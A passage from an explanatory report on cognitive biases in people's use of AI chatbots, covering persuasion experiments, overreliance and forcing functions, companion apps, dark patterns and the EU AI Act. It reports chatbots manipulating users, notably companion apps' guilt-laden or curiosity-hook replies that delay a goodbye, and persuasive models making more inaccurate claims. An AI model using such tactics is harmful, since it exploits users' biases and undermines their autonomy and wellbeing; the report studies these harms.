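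Facts persuade, but the more persuasive versions of the chatbots were also less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points and make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or about 6.6, would be inaccurate. The average version made 5.6 checkable claims per conversation, of which 16.0%, or about 0.9, were inaccurate.

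False claims do not seem to persuade better than true ones. Telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test. Perhaps a model that has to produce many factual claims quickly runs out of accurate ones.

Inaccuracy didn't noticeably make the chatbots less persuasive either. The newer version of GPT-4o persuaded people more than the older version, although a smaller share of its claims was accurate. If people could tell sound evidence from unsound, the newer version should have lost some of that advantage. They may have taken the amount of evidence as a sign of its quality. Like trust in fluency, this shortcut works better with people than with a program that can produce twenty plausible statements in a few seconds, whether or not they are true.

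Evidence changed people's minds in both the conspiracy trials and the political trials, but the trials differed in whether the change brought people closer to the truth. The chatbots in the conspiracy trials argued against theories, many of which the evidence clearly contradicts, while those in the political trials argued for whichever side the researchers assigned. Willingness to listen to evidence therefore helps people when a chatbot is correcting a false belief, but exposes them to manipulation when it is arguing for an assigned side.

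Conversation itself seems to make chatbots more persuasive. In the political experiments, conversations with two models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. In the conspiracy experiments, the full conversation was only about 27% more effective than a single message, and the true advantage could be close to zero. The advantage may have been smaller there because the single message already answered the reasons each person had just given, as a conversation would. A conversation also has room for more facts than a 200-word message.

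### Who chooses the argument

In all these trials, the researchers chose which argument participants heard, whereas in ordinary use people decide what to ask, how to word it and whether to continue. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political conversations with an AI outside a survey. Cheng's participants were more willing to return to a chatbot that had taken their side. Confirmation bias may therefore have most of its effect before the argument starts, by determining which arguments people hear. A believer who asks a chatbot for the best evidence that the Moon landings were faked will have a different conversation from the one in the trial, especially if the chatbot is sycophantic.

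No experiment described here lets people choose between a chatbot that agrees with them and one that opposes them, then tracks their beliefs. An experiment could give half of the participants this choice and assign the rest to one of the two chatbots at random. If beliefs changed less among those who could choose, the difference would measure the effect of selective listening.

### What remains after the conversation

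Persuasion by chatbot can last. The fall in conspiracy beliefs was still present two months later, so participants were probably not just telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. In the political experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. Political effects may fade because people keep hearing about the issues from other sources, whereas they probably seldom hear about the details of conspiracy theories, such as the temperature at which steel weakens. The experiments on agreement measured people's views only straight after the conversation, so nobody knows whether people encouraged by a chatbot to think they were right will still think so when they next meet the other person.

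A chatbot can correct people's beliefs without improving their judgment. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for a month. In each session, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with an AI system based on GPT-4o, and could then change their answers. Afterwards they judged new items alone. The AI improved their performance by 21% on average while they were using it. But by the fourth week, their performance on new items without it was 15.3% worse than at the start, mainly because they missed more fakes.

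The decline is weaker evidence than the gain. Everyone used the AI, so the experiment can't show that people would have done better without it. They might have done worse because they were bored or because the new items in the last session were harder. Each person judged only four new items alone per session, so chance could have affected the scores a lot. The 21% gain probably overstates how much the AI helps, because the researchers had tested the system beforehand and removed the items it got wrong.

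However, that selection makes the lack of progress more striking. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, people adopted an AI's errors. Here the AI usually had the right answer and explained it, yet people still did not get better at spotting fakes themselves. The explanations may have been too specific. Someone who learns that a picture of an explosion is fake because no news agency reported the event still has to notice the method and remember to use it on the next picture. The system used evidence to try to persuade people, as in the conspiracy trials. A chatbot that asked them what they would check first might teach them more, but it would probably change fewer minds at the time.

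## Design and law: reducing the biases or exploiting them

A chatbot's designers decide when its answer appears, how certain it sounds and how it responds when a user wants to leave. These choices can reduce users' biases or exploit them. According to von Felten's position paper *Beyond Isolation* (2025), researchers still have no framework for matching each bias people show when using AI with a remedy. Designers therefore borrow remedies from fields such as medicine and have to test them again with AI.

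### Making people think first

Doctors sometimes work through a checklist or take a compulsory pause before settling on a diagnosis. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick judgments. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether they also reduce overreliance on AI. The analysis included 199 of the 260 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in each, and replaced it with one that had fewer carbohydrates but a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

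One version of the task had no AI. In two others, people saw the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation that listed the ingredients it had recognised and compared possible replacements. One of these two also stated how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure. The last three versions used forcing functions, so people saw the suggestion and explanation only after they had done one of the following:

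- clicked a button to ask for them;
- waited 30 seconds;
- given their own answer, which they could then change.

| Result | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Whole answer right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

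Forcing functions reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%, but people with no AI still did much better on the meals that the AI got wrong. There was also no overall gain. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply roughly how often people found the right ingredient when it was right:

suggestion at once: (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08)/0.75 ≈ 0.72;

forcing function: (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27)/0.75 ≈ 0.67.

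People who had to think first apparently used good advice slightly less. Good advice was three times as common as bad, so this small loss nearly cancelled the gain.

Participants found the versions with forcing functions more complex. On average, they also trusted and liked these versions slightly less, though these differences were not statistically significant. People who trusted and liked their version less tended to do better when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses between designs based on user ratings could therefore pick the one that produces more overreliance.

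Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing functions mainly benefited people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking. Acceptance of the AI's wrong ingredient fell from 77% to 57% in this half of the sample and from 50% to 37% in the other half, where the drop was not statistically significant. But a significant result in only one group does not prove that the groups differ. The share who found the right ingredient despite wrong advice rose by similar amounts in the two halves, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. The halves differed more on the whole answer, which included the replacement. However, trust and liking fell only among people with a high need for cognition.

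Later research on reducing overreliance has had mixed results. In a 2026 review of 22 studies by Raees and Papangelis, interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. Some of these interventions were not forcing functions, so the count does not measure how well friction alone works.

Some recent experiments suggest that the kind of friction matters, because people tend to do whatever ends it soonest. In the study by Beck and colleagues, people accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct any error they reported. In Joshi and Vogel's study, participants wrote longer prompts to shorten their wait. A designer who wants users to check an answer should therefore make sure that skipping the check is not the quickest way to finish.

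Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing functions only where they are likely to improve the decision. A chatbot might prompt users to give their own answer first when a mistake would be serious or when the model's confidence is low. Relying on confidence works only if the model is more likely to be wrong when its confidence is low.

### Uncertainty, explanations and training

An AI's stated confidence is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of the questions where it reports high confidence and on 60% of those where it reports low confidence, with equal numbers of each. A user who would get 70% of each kind right without help scores 75% by always following the AI. They score (90 + 70)/2 = 80% by following only its high-confidence answers and answering the rest themselves. This advantage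 disappears if the questions that are hard for the AI are just as hard for the user.

In the experiment with meals, adding the AI's confidence to the explanation made no significant difference. But only about 44 people on average used each version with AI, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. People also need to be able to act on the doubt. Someone who sees "60% confident" but has no idea of the answer may still find the AI's suggestion the best available.

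An AI's explanations often fail to help people spot its bad advice. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, participants could see from the list of recognised ingredients that the AI had overlooked something on the plate, yet they accepted most of its wrong choices. Buçinca's team argues that checking each explanation takes effort, so people form a general opinion of the AI instead. They cite research by Bansal and colleagues in which people took explanations as a general sign of competence, which can increase overreliance, and a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which explanations did not help clinicians choosing antidepressants to detect wrong recommendations.

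Participants' lack of knowledge may be another reason. People without AI found the right ingredient in only about half of the meals that the AI got wrong, so many participants may have noticed that an ingredient was missing from the list without realising that it mattered. A forcing function can't give people that knowledge by making them think longer.

Tests of explanations can also make them look better than they are. Some researchers ask participants to predict an AI's answer from its explanation. This task makes people read the explanation closely, which they may not do when making their own decisions.

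Some forms of explanation seem more promising. Von Felten reports that Ha and Kim found text and pictures could both reduce confirmation bias, with text apparently working better. Von Felten also recommends icon arrays, which show a group of people as rows of small symbols. For the breast cancer test described earlier, an array could show 107 women with a positive result and colour the 8 who have cancer, so readers don't have to work out the base rate.

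Training teaches people about biases in the hope that they will remember the lesson when they need it. Buçinca and colleagues, summarizing medical research, report that forcing functions improved diagnoses more than training did. Experience alone may not teach people much either, since the participants whom Rani and colleagues followed for a month got no better at spotting fake news without help. Training takes none of users' time when they make a decision, which makes it attractive to employers but may also be why it is less effective than forcing functions.

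### Counting the wrong answers that users accept

To test whether a new design reduces overreliance, a company can randomly assign users to the old or the new design, have the chatbot deliberately answer some questions wrongly, and compare how many wrong answers each group accepts.

The test needs more people than many companies might expect. Suppose that users accept 40% of the wrong answers with the old design, and the company wants to be able to detect a fall to 30%. Each person sees one wrong answer. By the usual conventions, the test should have at most a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. Each group then needs

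*n* = [1.96√(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84√(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.70)]²/(0.40 − 0.30)² ≈ 356 people.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, while 0.35 is the average of the two acceptance rates.

Many studies of these biases have only about 50 people, either in total or in each group. With 50 in each group, a study would detect a fall in acceptance from 40% to 30% only about 18% of the time. The difference would have to be about 19 percentage points to reach statistical significance, so a significant result would make the fall look nearly twice as large as it is. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect with groups of this size, the new design would have to reduce acceptance from 40% to about 15%.

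Showing each person several wrong answers reduces the number of people needed, but not in proportion, because someone who accepts one wrong answer is more likely to accept another. With six wrong answers per person and a correlation of 0.3 between them, each group needs 356 × (1 + 5 × 0.3)/6, or about 150 people. But too many errors would make users suspicious, which would make the product seem safer than it is.

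The company also has to count how often people reject right answers. Suppose the new design lowers acceptance of wrong answers from 40% to 30%, but also lowers acceptance of right answers from 90% to 85%. If the chatbot is right on 90 of 100 questions, users accept one fewer wrong answer and reject 4.5 more right ones. The new design is then worth having only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which may well be true for questions about drug doses but is unlikely for film trivia.

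Testers should tell participants about the planted errors afterwards, because people can keep repeating an AI's mistakes when they no longer use it.

### Companion apps that delay a goodbye

Companies can use the same kind of experiment to find out what keeps people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied apps that offer a chatbot as a friend, a partner or a source of emotional support. In three sets of real conversations with chatbots, users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and in more than half of the longest ones. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave while the app can still reply.

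The researchers then had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. It said goodbye after four exchanges, and they checked whether the chatbot's reply tried to keep the user there by appealing to emotion. PolyBuzz did so in 59% of cases, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The average was 37.4% without Flourish and about 31% with it. Both averages count each app equally, so they don't show how often a typical user gets such replies.

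The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Replies implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot made up 21% of the manipulative ones, or about 8% of all replies from the five apps that used manipulation.

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion they had built on GPT-4. Participants then had to say goodbye, and the companion replied with one of six messages, assigned at random. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, another 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

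| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

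All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. De Freitas and colleagues report that these replies increased the number of messages by up to 14 times, but the multiple is large because people who received a neutral goodbye sent almost none. The most effective reply added about three messages and 82 seconds. Some of that increase was almost inevitable, since anyone who wanted to hear the "one more thing" had to ask.

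According to participants' ratings of their feelings, curiosity explained part of that hint's effect, though apparently only a small part. Anger helped explain why the manipulative replies drew more messages, as people wrote back to complain or to insist on leaving. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects, even though some replies seemed designed to cause guilt. These explanations are less certain than the effects themselves, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings.

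Politeness may also have kept people in the chat. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message. People answered politely in about 43% of these conversations and repeated that they wanted to leave in 75%. One participant reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". Heyselaar found no politeness towards desktop computers, but a chatbot that begs someone to stay gives them far more reason to be polite than a desktop computer does. The experiment didn't include a human partner for comparison, so people might have stayed even longer for a person.

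A chat has no correct length, so another minute of conversation is hard to call an error. The best available standard is the user's own wish to leave, but in this experiment the researchers had told people when to say goodbye. Someone who closes an app because they need to sleep may resist the hint more firmly, or may give in every night. In a further experiment, the hint worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation. It therefore doesn't need a long relationship to work, but the experiment did not test its effect after months of use.

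Companies have some reason to avoid the cruder tactics, which made people want to leave the app for good. The hint, which was the most effective tactic, did not, so customers' complaints are unlikely to stop companies from using it. It might even do well in a company's own tests if they measure only time spent and satisfaction.

### Manipulation beyond the goodbye

Delaying a goodbye is an example of a dark pattern, a deceptive or manipulative design choice that may work against the user's interests. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, describes 37 such patterns that could occur in chatbots. The report draws them from earlier research on websites, games and other technology, and sorts them into five groups: exploiting personal data, misleading users, prolonging use, creating a false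 emotional connection and pressing people to spend money.

Several of these patterns rely on biases in the taxonomy at the start of this report. Companies benefit from status quo bias when they train on users' chatbot conversations unless the user changes a setting. Replika rewards people for logging in on consecutive days, and they can spend the rewards on clothes for their companion or furniture for its room. Customizing the companion and its room might also create an IKEA effect, though nobody seems to have tested that.

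Even a protective feature can contain a dark pattern. ChatGPT sometimes suggests a break after a long conversation. In the version that Joshi and colleagues reproduce, a large black button is labeled "Keep chatting", while the option to leave is a line of small text, "This was helpful". OpenAI could easily test whether this layout keeps people talking by showing half of users two buttons that look the same apart from their labels.

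The report lists possible patterns, with examples, but does not measure how common or harmful they are. Joshi and colleagues say, for instance, that they have no evidence of companies showing advertisements to users at vulnerable moments. They also accept that some people want a companion that acts as if it had feelings, and recommend making this opt-in. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) found little scientific evidence so far that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, although studies increasingly link chatbot use with such harm. People who are already lonely or distressed may use chatbots more, which could explain part of that link.

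A dark pattern also doesn't prove that a company meant to manipulate anyone. A language model may have learned to plead with users from fiction, or from training that rewarded long conversations. De Freitas and colleagues could not tell which of these caused the replies they collected. But no dark patterns were found in Flourish, which shows that companies can avoid them.

### Using biases for the user's good

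In *BIASeD*, Gulati and colleagues proposed that AI systems should understand human biases and make use of them. A well-meaning designer could, for example, have a health chatbot put the most important instruction at the end of its answer, because people remember the end of a list better than the middle. A savings chatbot could suggest a sensible monthly amount first, so that anchoring pulls the user's choice towards it.

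One objection is that users have not agreed to this. Designers can reply that they can't avoid influencing users, since some instruction has to come last and some figure has to come first. This reply works well for the health chatbot, whose users would hardly mind if they learned how its instructions were ordered. It is weaker for the savings chatbot, because the right amount to save depends on the person's circumstances and a bank may profit from a higher amount.

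Designers also impose forcing functions on people for their own good, and some people who benefit dislike them. But forcing functions encourage people to examine the evidence and leave them free to reach any conclusion. Anchoring and curiosity hooks move people towards a result the designer has already chosen, whether or not there is a good reason for it. Designers therefore need much stronger grounds for using anchoring or curiosity hooks, especially when their employer gains from the result.

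Telling users about a technique does not mean they have agreed to it, and may not protect them. Joshi and colleagues point out that dark patterns can work even on people who know they are talking to a machine. A better solution is to let users decide in advance, for instance through a setting that makes the chatbot ask for their own answer first or end conversations at bedtime. But the people who choose such a setting may be those who need it least. An employer or a hospital can reasonably make a forcing function compulsory where mistakes would harm someone else, but a companion app has no comparable reason to overrule an adult who wants to leave.

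### What European law forbids and requires

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. According to *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban covers a system's effects as well as its purpose, and it applies even if nobody intended to manipulate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

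De Freitas and colleagues argue that manipulative goodbyes fit the Act's description of manipulative techniques. That alone would not make them illegal. Keeping a user for 82 extra seconds is hardly significant harm, but a court might decide differently if a companion app kept a depressed teenager awake every night. Proving such a case would require evidence that the design caused the harm, which researchers still mostly lack.

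The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Act's transparency rules, which include a duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI, have also applied since August 2026. These rules can stop a chatbot from passing as a person, but De Freitas's participants stayed in the conversation even though they knew they were talking to an AI.

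Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output (the article's term is "automation bias") and can disregard or override it. The Act classifies systems largely by their intended use, so Article 14 covers software that ranks job applicants, but not a general chatbot that someone at home asks about a rash.

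These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit, as the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, they start on 2 August 2028.

The delay gives companies time to find out which designs work. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it, given that forcing functions improved doctors' diagnoses more than training did. Staff could see a warning on the screen and still accept most of the system's errors. A test with planted errors would reveal this before an applicant loses a job or a patient gets the wrong treatment.

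The same amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also weakened the Act's rule on training. Companies that provide or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it sufficiently. Now they only have to take measures to support that understanding, because lawmakers considered the stricter duty too burdensome, particularly for small firms.
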